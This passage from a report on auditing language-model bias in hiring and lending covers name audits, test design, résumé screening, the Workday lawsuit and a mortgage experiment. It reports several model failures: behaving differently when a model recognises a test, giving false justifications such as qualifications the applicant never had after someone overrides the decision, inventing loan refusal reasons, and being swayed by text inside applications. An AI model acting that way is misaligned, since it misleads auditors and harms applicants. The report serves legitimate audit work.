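|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | 46 | 5.6% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 0.5 | 11.7% |
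| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 | 7.4% |

Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for 14 tests. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, no later model significantly did, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align newer models reversed the bias, but they did not test this explanation, and only one of their models dates from before 2024.

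The results for GPT-oss-120b show why an auditor should report the number of split pairs as well as the gap between groups. The model accepted the two groups at almost the same rate, but it accepted only 13% of applicants overall and split 2,803 pairs, accepting one applicant and rejecting the other. About 45% of its acceptances went to an applicant whose match it rejected. Gao and colleagues did not repeat any requests, so their results don't show how many splits came from the name and how many from random variation in the model's answers. They used the setting that makes answers as repeatable as possible, but it does not guarantee identical answers.

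To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 7.84 × *s* / *g*² matched pairs, where *s* is the share of pairs in which the two applications get different decisions and *g* is the smallest gap worth detecting. If *s* is 5.8%, the auditor needs about 1,140 pairs to detect a gap of 2 percentage points and about 18,200 to detect a gap of half a point. A pilot of a few hundred pairs gives a rough estimate of *s*.

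The formula assumes the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues used each job advert for four pairs, so they also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole adverts. An auditor who puts 40 names on each of 12 résumés gets 480 applications that cover only 12 careers.

### A null result and how far it reaches

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, found that 14 models gave minority claimants slightly higher ratings when they judged requests for charitable aid one at a time, but placed some of the same groups lower when they ranked several requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this pattern would also appear in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

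Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles in each field, put 40 names on each, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking of four applicants. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones and women with men, which gave 36 planned contrasts across the three fields and three formats. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092, which would be significant in a single test. This difference is in the same direction as most of Gao and colleagues' results.

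A test may find no disparity because it is too insensitive to detect one, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, but with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so it could not distinguish that disparity from zero. The largest ranking gap in Lukk's study was 0.067 positions. The analysis would therefore detect a large bias, but not one of the size in dispute.

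For small gaps, an equivalence test is more useful than an ordinary significance test. An ordinary test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero, so an insignificant result could mean that there is no gap or that the test was too small to detect one. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap as large as a margin fixed in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin for rankings at Lukk's 0.067 positions. They had too few hiring rankings at first to rule out a gap that large, so they collected 12,000 more rankings of individual applicants. The combined data ruled out any gap between Black and White names larger than 0.052 positions.

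They added no such data for lending or triage. The smallest ranking gap they could reliably detect was 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they could have missed a gap of 0.067 in either field. The null result for rankings is therefore firmer in hiring than in lending. For ratings, the study was precise enough in all three fields, although in hiring it only just excluded the published gap, with a bound of 0.084 points against a margin of 0.090.

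Two cautions apply even to hiring. The researchers disclose that they decided to collect the extra rankings after seeing the first result. The margins come from a study of charitable aid and are not based on the harm a job applicant would suffer. An employer should set its own margin before the test, such as the largest difference in interview rates it would be willing to defend.

### When the model can tell it is a test

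If a ranking test puts four applications in one prompt and they differ only in the name, the test's purpose is obvious. Tests that present one application at a time mostly avoid this weakness. When Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among claimants who differed only in name, most models split the money equally nearly every time, and the average gap between White and other claimants was $36. The gap rose to $121 when the claimants' stories also differed.

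This second design, a disguised bundle, uses prompts that look like ordinary comparisons. The auditor arranges the names so that the effect of race appears only when many bundles are analyzed together. Here is the smallest complete set for four applications, ranked from A (strongest) to D (weakest).

| Bundle | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, White name | B, Black name | C, Hispanic name | D, Asian name |
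| 2 | B, Hispanic name | A, Asian name | D, White name | C, Black name |
| 3 | C, Asian name | D, Hispanic name | A, Black name | B, White name |
| 4 | D, Black name | C, White name | B, Asian name | A, Hispanic name |

In each set of applications, each group's names appear once on every application and once in every position. If the model still ranks Black names lower on average over many sets, neither the quality of the applications nor their order can be the reason.

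Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied the applicants in every undisguised bundle. This does not prove that the models were hiding a racial preference, because the applications were equally good, the prompt allowed ties, and the models also tied the applicants in every bundle where the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. Whether or not they were hiding one, a tie does not show how a model treats applicants who differ, so only the disguised bundles produced usable rankings.

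To measure whether the models recognized the test, the researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked what it was for. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they called every undisguised bundle and 70% of the disguised ones a fairness test. But they also gave that answer for 74% of bundles in which all the names came from one race and sex, so the list probably suggested it. When they answered in their own words, the models described 89% of the undisguised bundles, 2% of the disguised ones and none of the single applications as bias tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *EvalDetectBench* that questions that measure recognition well in one model can do little better than guessing in another.

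It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a sentence in the prompt announcing a test reduced bias in almost every model. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Both could be true, since announcing a test may affect a model more than recognising one unprompted does. Until the evidence is clearer, an auditor should assume that an obvious test may understate bias.

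### Why the studies disagree

Sample size does not explain why Gao and colleagues found gaps and Vohra and Ravikiran did not. In the yes-or-no hiring test, Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably have detected an average gap of about half a point, and they measured a gap of 0.2 points.

The choice of applications is a more likely reason. Twelve profiles, ten Black names and five models make 600 decisions, so a gap of 0.2 points is a single decision. Names hardly ever changed a decision in that test. A name can change a decision only when the application is close to the cut-off, and perhaps few of the 12 profiles were. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 job adverts with a new set of applicants for each, which gave them many more borderline cases. Even so, most of their models gave different decisions to the two applicants in fewer than one pair in ten. An auditor should include plenty of applications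 close to the live system's cut-off.

The two studies also have only one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black-coded names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran break down ratings and rankings by model, but not yes-or-no decisions, so the two results for Qwen are not directly comparable.

Changing the question put to a model can reverse which gender it favors. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini answered yes for women more often than for men, by 1.85 points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, the same model's salary estimates averaged $899 higher for men, although the male and female versions also differed in their adjectives. Lukk cites a 2024 experiment by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B selected women more often for hiring but assigned them lower salaries. An employer that uses one model for both hiring and salary decisions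 needs to test it on each.

Prompts differ in less obvious ways. Gao and colleagues gave the model the employer, job title, place and date, but no description of the work, which may make a model rely more on the name. Vohra and Ravikiran turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. When they turned it on for two models in a small exploratory test, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

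Forced ranking could explain part of the conflict with Lukk. Vohra and Ravikiran let models give equal ranks, and say that earlier side-by-side audits required a strict order. A model that must rank equally good applicants in a strict order has to put one of them last, and a small preference that a tie would have hidden can determine which one. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's aid requests through their five models, both of Lukk's gaps reappeared in the same direction, but neither was statistically significant. The reversal may therefore depend on something in those requests.

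### Checks for a defensible test

A result from one format applies only to that format. The auditor should test every format the live system uses, and at least one other if the vendor wants to make a general claim about the model. The auditor should also plant disparities in each format, including one as small as the gap they hope to rule out.

**Rotating the order.** In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. Order matters much more when a model chooses between two close options. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models picked the better of two summaries, and swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on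 the model. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' choices shift further towards the top as the list gets longer.

Rotating the order in the test, as in the table of bundles, removes this effect from the estimate but not from the live system. If the software lists applicants alphabetically, people with surnames early in the alphabet may benefit, and some ethnic groups have more of these surnames than others. The auditor should therefore also run the test in the order the live system uses.

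Analysing only part of the data can produce a false gap between groups unless each group's names appear equally often on each application. Vohra and Ravikiran almost reported such a gap after rerunning part of the hiring test with reworded instructions. Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones, but the smaller run had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording fell to 0.01 points.

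Morla and colleagues caught an error in a draft of their own paper. They had measured the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores and compared it with the typical difference between the scores of two identical requests. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which looked like substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the excess came from comparing six scores with two. The correct comparison is with the spread across six identical requests.

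### What a null result does not certify

A null result applies only to the model version, prompt, cues and groups in the test. A test that used only names reveals little about how the model treats age or disability. Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their result as a certificate of fairness.

The average gap between men and women can be zero even if a model favours men for warehouse jobs and women for care work, because the two gaps can cancel out. The same can happen in a log of real decisions. The auditor should therefore plan separate tests for the main types of job, with enough matched pairs in each to detect a gap.

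The most important limit of this test is that it can detect disparate treatment but not most disparate impact, because the two applications are identical apart from the cue. A model that marks down every applicant with a career gap would pass, because a man and a woman with the same gap would get the same low score. Only a comparison of real outcomes would show that the model rejects more women.

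## Auditing a hiring workflow

A screening model that treats every name alike can still reject good applicants, because it may be unable to tell them from weaker ones. A hiring audit therefore also has to check whether the model identifies relevant qualifications and whether the employer's settings let it use them.

### Whether the screener picks the better applicant

An auditor cannot tell from an employer's records whether a model picks the better-qualified applicant, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed and past hiring decisions may have been mistaken. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by building pairs of résumés in which one applicant was better qualified by design. They collected 186 job adverts in 25 categories and used language models to list each job's required and preferred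 qualifications and to write a résumé that met exactly the required ones. They then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. Nine models compared the résumés two at a time and could pick one or decline to choose.

The table shows how often six of the models picked the better-qualified applicant when Claude Sonnet 4 had written the variants. Most models did slightly better on variants by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

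| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 84% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 66% | 76% |

Llama scored 44%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, mainly because it often declined to choose, not because it preferred weaker applicants. Declining accounted for 94% of its errors, and the median for all nine models was 93%. A product that must produce a ranked list cannot decline, so its auditor should run the test without that option. The first column matters most because applicants for a competitive job often differ very little.

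The researchers also tested pairs of applicants with the same qualifications in different words, plus a cue to race or sex. The right answer was to decline to choose. Llama 3.3 70B did so for 96% of the software-engineering pairs. An auditor who ran only this test would think that result excellent, without knowing how often the model also declined when one applicant was better. GPT-5 declined for 98% of the software-engineering pairs but only 84% of the nurse-practitioner pairs, so a result for one job may not hold for another. Some models that did choose gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

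All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher. However, the invented résumés were tidier than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues repeated the software-engineering test with anonymised résumés from Reddit, the average success rate fell by nine percentage points.

A high score shows only that a model can compare a résumé with a job advert. If the advert requires a degree that the job does not need, an accurate screener will reject capable applicants who lack one. The employer needs separate evidence that its requirements predict good work.

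An employer can run the same test on its own job adverts, using the prompt it already uses for hiring, and have people who know the job check that each "better" résumé is better. With 200 pairs and a success rate of 90%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

### Testing the system as the employer has set it up

The same model can appear to judge résumés well or poorly depending on the form of answer the employer asks for. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this with 14 Indian job descriptions in fields such as law, medicine and software. For each job they made a basic résumé and 14 variants, each missing one to three required qualifications or containing one to three extra preferred ones, making 210 résumés in total. Fifteen experts reviewed the job criteria and the intended order of the variants, with an average agreement of 81%.

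Four models judged the résumés in six ways: a decision to shortlist or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two applicants, and a ranking of four. The researchers repeated each request 20 times to allow for random variation.

Scores out of 100 generally tracked qualifications best. MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé for one software job an average of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the résumé lacked three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it had three extra preferred ones. The model shortlisted every version every time when asked only whether to shortlist or reject.

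To shortlist applicants by score, an employer needs a pass mark, and the right mark differs between models. The mark that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73. If an employer keeps a pass mark of 60 when its vendor replaces the model, different applicants could therefore get through.

Checklists can also be wrong, though they look easier to verify. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but they detected missing required ones at rates ranging from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An auditor should compare a sample of completed checklists with the résumés, including entries marked "present".

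The order of the résumés affected the models' choices. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first, and all four models picked it more often when it came second. In groups of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last. Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite in their disguised rankings, where the applicant listed first benefited, so an auditor has to measure the direction of the effect in the system they are auditing.

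Roy and colleagues found little or no bias by name, and surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes had no significant effect on scores or shortlisting. Individual results could still differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B scored two versions of one résumé at 55 and 78 when only the surname differed, and other cases went the opposite way. The researchers chose these examples afterwards from many comparisons, so the examples are not evidence of caste bias. But at many pass marks, a 23-point difference would decide whether an applicant passed.

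**Who may change the rules.** A recruiter may be allowed to request an assessment but not to waive a required qualification. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied with 65% of unauthorised requests to drop a requirement and shortlist the applicant. When the prompt also stated who could change what, they complied with 6%. The surrounding software should also enforce those permissions, because a model can fail to follow a rule in its prompt. Text inside an application can also influence a screener, so an audit should check the system's defences against this influence.

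Roy and colleagues conclude that models' decisions and justifications often diverge, but in their data this happened mainly when someone succeeded in overriding the screener. Of 2,191 attempts to reverse a decision, 93 succeeded. In all 93, the justification gained a new fault, such as listing a missing qualification as met. This happened in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. A manager's exception could therefore appear in the file as a qualification the applicant never had. The employer should record exceptions separately, with the name of whoever approved them.

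### What summaries and notes pass on

Even if a screener doesn't score applicants, it can also affect them through the descriptions recruiters read before opening their files. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, the November 2026 study of matched résumés, five models wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences for each version. The recommendations for women contained a larger share of words suggesting warmth, and those for men contained a larger share suggesting assertiveness. The average gaps were at most 2.3 percentage points.

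Most of the difference came from the wording of the résumés, in which the researchers had described the women with words such as "empathetic" and the men with words such as "decisive". When they gave both versions the same wording, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect in only one of 16 tests, and that effect went against the stereotype. Self-description can still matter, because if women and men describe the same work differently, a note can make that difference look like an independent assessment.

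The study cites two earlier experiments on summaries. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found that cues to sex hardly changed the summaries. Cues to race changed them more, and for the most affected model, Mixtral 8x7B, about 17% of the statistical tests found a difference. The other is the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues that included the chief executive's résumé. Overall, their judges were about as consistent with the full summary as with the résumé, but the summary's three factual sentences did not fully offset changes in its one evaluative sentence. In the tenth of cases where the name most changed how much initiative the evaluative sentence attributed to the applicant, 15.2% of applicants received fit scores at least two points apart under different names, compared with 7.2% when the judges read the résumé.

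The evaluative sentence was more likely to change sharply for applicants with many past jobs, and usually less likely to for those who closely matched the advert. People with varied careers may therefore be more exposed. As a simple safeguard, Nghiem and colleagues suggest summarising each résumé twice under the same name and sending the cases that change to a human. This needs no data on race or sex and would catch most name-sensitive summaries, but it would not detect a model that consistently marks one group down.

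### Harms that tests of race and sex miss

New York City's hiring law requires bias audits only for race and sex, but other traits can matter as much. *Before a Human Reads the Name* cites a review of field experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found that discrimination against disabled and older applicants was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it mentioned disability-related awards.

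**Disability.** An auditor can repeat that test by giving one résumé an award or membership that suggests a disability and giving the control résumé an equivalent one that does not. The control needs one because any extra award might change the score. Tests of games and video interviews need disabled participants, since changing a résumé will not show that a timed puzzle is unusable with a screen reader.

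Removing the date of birth does little to test for age bias, because graduation years and old jobs also suggest an applicant's age. A better test compares two applicants with the same last 15 years of work, one of whom also has 15 earlier years of relevant experience. A lower score for the longer career would be hard to justify.

**Career gaps.** Illness, childcare and military service all leave gaps, so the auditor should compare otherwise identical résumés with and without a gap and measure how much the gap lowers the pass rate. The impact ratio alone can miss this effect. Suppose a screener passes 30% of applicants without a gap and 15% of those with one, and 5% of men and 20% of women have gaps. The pass rates are then 29.25% for men and 27% for women. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold, even though a gap halves an applicant's chance of passing.

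**Non-native English.** An auditor can ask fluent second-language speakers to rewrite résumés without changing the facts. The scores should not fall unless the job needs polished writing. One reason to check is a 2024 study of a different form of English, cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, which found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. If the employer records interviews, the auditor should also compare some transcripts with the recordings, because the model will score a transcription error as part of the applicant's answer.

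### When many employers use the same tool

Wrongly rejecting a job applicant is far more serious if every employer does it than if only one does. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one tool that makes the same error every time, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so no employer would detect the difference by auditing only its own decisions.

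A hiring tool that favours no group can still be harmful if it systematically excludes applicants on arbitrary grounds. Nghiem and colleagues cite Creel and Hellman's argument that such exclusion is wrong in itself.

Real tools fall between these two extremes, because employers advertise different jobs and choose different settings. The vendor is best placed to find out where its product falls. Among people who applied for similar jobs at several employers, it can count how many scored below the cut-off everywhere and compare that with the number expected if the results were independent. Some applicants will be rejected everywhere because they are unqualified, so recruiters should also review blind a sample of the résumés of those rejected everywhere. Linking people across employers creates a privacy risk, so the vendor needs a lawful basis for it and should replace names with codes.

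### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main US lawsuit over shared screening tools is Derek Mobley's 2023 suit against Workday, a large vendor of HR software. Mobley alleges that he was turned down for more than 100 positions at companies that used Workday's screening tools (HR Dive, 2026). He and the plaintiffs who joined him allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, as reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

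Federal job discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let a case against the software vendor Workday proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their screening to its software. She reached a similar conclusion under California law on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, so its liability need not depend on the employer's. Applicants outside California can use the state's law too, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there.

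On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday as a group. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court identified a single alleged policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. The shared injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms, so differences in the applicants' qualifications did not matter at that stage. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the bar for this first step is low and that the court looks more closely after the parties exchange evidence.

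In March 2026, Judge Lin held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* that the federal age discrimination law allows applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. According to Law360's case page, she refused in early July to let Workday appeal that question immediately.

The June ruling also allowed a disability claim about proxies to proceed. One plaintiff alleges that the tools can infer illness from medical leave or gaps in employment. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants and struck out a theory that treated Workday as an employer, because the plaintiffs had not had permission to add either one.

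More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination collective against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the collective and refuse the plaintiffs' proposed wider class action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of these people. The case concerns three features, built by two companies, that each customer switches on and configures. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data exchanged in the case do not include it.

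Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is good evidence that one cannot tell from a rejection alone whether a tool was involved, but weak evidence that the tools make no difference, because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. Settling whether they make a difference would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants with the features on and off.

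The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. The decisions so far concern which claims can proceed, who can join them and what evidence the parties must share.

### What employers and vendors should record

Much of the dispute in *Mobley* is about facts that the parties could establish from an ordinary log. An auditor could also use the records below to run the tests in this section on real cases.

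| Record | Who should keep it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Features switched on for each job, with dates, settings and model version | Vendor and employer | Whether a tool assessed a particular applicant |
| The score, rank or summary exactly as the recruiter saw it | Employer | What information the recruiter had |
| Whether and when a recruiter opened the application | Employer | Whether a human considered the applicant |
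| The job requirements and pass mark in force that day | Employer | Whether the result followed the employer's own rules |
| Each exception and who approved it | Employer | Whether the applicant had the qualification or someone waived it |
| Age, race, sex and disability, where applicants volunteer them, stored away from recruiters | Employer or a trusted third party | Whether results differ between groups |
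| Results for the same person at different employers, under a code | Vendor | Whether one error follows people from job to job |

The contract should specify which party keeps each record and for how long, and should let the employer export its data if it changes vendors. Otherwise the employer may lose the scores behind a disputed rejection when its old account closes.

Law360 reports that in June 2026 the court let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered it. A vendor that keeps its tests secret may struggle to rely on them in its defence, and its customers cannot check them. Before buying, an employer should ask the vendor for at least one test whose methods and results the employer can show to a regulator or a court.

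## Auditing a credit workflow

In the US, a refused loan applicant gets an adverse action notice that gives reasons, while a rejected job applicant may never hear why. Loan applicants can use those reasons to decide what to fix before applying again and what to dispute, so an audit of lending has to check whether the reasons are true as well as who got the loan.

### Where language models affect a loan

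A language model can change the outcome of a loan application even when it doesn't make the decision. Suppose an applicant earns $2,500 every two weeks, about $5,417 a month, and pays $1,900 a month on debts, which is 35% of income. If a model that reads payslips treats the $2,500 as monthly pay, the calculated share rises to 76% and the lender refuses the loan. The notice then gives excessive debt as the reason, which is the lender's real reason but rests on a false figure.

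Vendors also build AI into mortgage software to check for fraud, review finished files and write to customers, according to JBizNews' *Mortgage lenders face strict new AI governance under GSE mandates*. Some lenders let AI assess the application itself. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those, 63% used outside products for tasks such as sorting documents, underwriting (deciding whether to lend) and scoring risk. The survey counted AI of every kind, so the share using language models was probably lower.

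The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must give specific, principal reasons and cannot simply refer to its internal standards. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), lenders must also explain accurately why they charged someone a higher rate, and these duties apply to machine-learning models as they do to any other method.

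### An experiment with 8,373 mortgage applications

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the racial make-up of a neighbourhood changes a model's decision or the reasons it gives. They started with home-loan applications from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas that US lenders had refused in 2023. Lenders must report such refusals to the government, with reasons chosen from nine standard codes, such as "debt-to-income ratio", "collateral" and "other".

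Every application came from a census tract, an area of a few thousand people, that was at least 50% Black, 50% Hispanic or 30% Asian. For each application, the researchers looked for a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% White and less than 20% Hispanic. That tract's income relative to the metropolitan area's median had to be within 10% of the original tract's. They found a match for 8,373 applications.

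Each application then went to the models in two versions, which differed only in the two lines giving the tract's relative income and its percentage of minority residents. The applicant's income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value) stayed the same. The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-Open-Finance-8B, which its developers had adapted for finance. Running each model on both versions under four sets of instructions produced 267,936 evaluations in total.

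Five states and three comparisons (Black, Hispanic or Asian areas against White ones) make 15 combinations. The table shows the results when the model was given no instruction about fairness. The last column covers only applications that the model refused in both versions, so a difference there means the model gave the same applicant more reasons in one version than in the other.

| Model | Average gap in refusal rates | Combinations where the model refused minority-area versions significantly more often | Combinations where it gave them significantly more reasons |
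|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic areas in New York. Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the White-area ones. The impact ratio for approvals is 0.69.

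Mistral would have passed an audit of approvals for the same group. It refused 20.9% of the applications in each version, an impact ratio of 1.00. Yet among the applications it refused in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the White-area ones. An applicant can't learn from "other" what to fix or dispute. Those two percentages are based on at most 78 applications, but Mistral gave "other" significantly more often to minority-area versions in 11 of the 15 combinations.

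**Reasons without evidence.** In the New York Hispanic pairs where Llama-3.1-8B refused both versions, it cited collateral for 39.7% of minority-area versions and 25.4% of White-area versions, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. The finance model cited credit history, although the prompt contained no information about it. In the Georgia pairs for Black areas, it did so in 52.6% of minority-area refusals and 45.9% of White-area refusals. An auditor who looked only at the 6.7-point gap would miss the worse fault of inventing a credit problem in about half of the refusals for both versions.

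The researchers also compared the models' reasons with those of the lenders that had refused the applications. They divided the number of codes on both lists by the number on at least one. If a lender cited only debt and a model cited debt, credit history and collateral, the score would be 0.33. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the models, agreement was slightly lower for the minority-area version, even though this was the version the lender had seen. The extra reasons were therefore mostly ones the lender had not cited.

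### Telling the model to be fair

Many deployers would respond by adding an instruction to the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions: comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, disregard the neighbourhood, and act as a fair-lending examiner. The table shows the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
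|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Comply with the Act | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Disregard the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

None of the three instructions narrowed the gap for all four models. Asking the models to comply with the Act also made some reasons vaguer. With that instruction, Qwen gave an average of 4.39 reasons for Black-area versions in Illinois and 5.21 for White-area versions. But it gave "other" as a reason for 68.1% of the Black-area versions, compared with 41.7% of the White-area ones.

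The researchers conclude that fairness instructions increase the disparity in "other", but their detailed results support this for only two of the three instructions. Without these instructions, minority-area versions got "other" significantly more often in 20 of the 60 combinations across all four models. That number rose to 35 when the models were asked to comply with the Act and to 29 when they were given the examiner role. It fell to 15 when they were told to disregard the neighbourhood, and the number of combinations in which minority-area versions got more reasons fell from 47 to 23. But Llama-3.1-8B then began to cite credit history more often for minority-area versions, in 10 of its 15 combinations. A lender that adds such an instruction needs to rerun the whole test, including the comparison of reasons.

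Deleting the minority percentage from the prompt would be simpler than asking the model to disregard it. The study did not test that.

### What the experiment can't show about real lenders

The percentage is also the main reason for caution. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as a proxy for race, but it states an area's minority share directly, so the model has little to infer. A live system is more likely to contain an address, which a model may or may not link to race. The experiment shows that these models' outputs change when the models are given the percentage. To find out whether an address has a similar effect on a lender's own model, an auditor should use the fields in the lender's real files and change only the address. Tract income should stay exactly the same, because in this experiment it could differ slightly between the two versions and may account for a little of the gap.

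Lenders had refused all the applications in the sample. A model would probably approve strong applications in either neighbourhood, so the gap among all applicants could be much smaller. If refused applications made up a tenth of the total and a model approved everyone else, a gap of 12 points among the refused would be 1.2 points overall. The sample also cannot be used to measure how often a model rejects borrowers whom a lender would have accepted.

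The prompts lacked credit scores, savings and employment history because the public data omit them. Without these details, the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. For Hispanic areas in Texas, about 53% of the eligible applications had no suitable match, and these unmatched applications may differ from the matched ones.

All four models are small, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The researchers did not test the larger models that lenders are more likely to use. They also sent every prompt in one fixed layout instead of the layout each model had learned in training. This can change how closely a model follows its standing instructions, which contained the lines about fairness, so the results with those lines are less reliable than the results without them.

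Newer models may behave differently. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap between names in lending. However, a name is a weaker cue than a stated percentage, and their lending rankings could have missed a small effect. Neither result can replace a test of the lender's own system.

Earlier experiments stated the applicant's race in the prompt. Bowen and colleagues (2024) turned 1,000 real mortgage records into 6,000 test applications, varied race and credit score, and found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's decisions. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) varied only the race of simulated applicants and found larger gaps than those in historical lending. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and few lenders would include race in a prompt. Agarwal and colleagues point out that neither experiment could compare a model's reasons with a real lender's.

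### Checking the reasons in a live system

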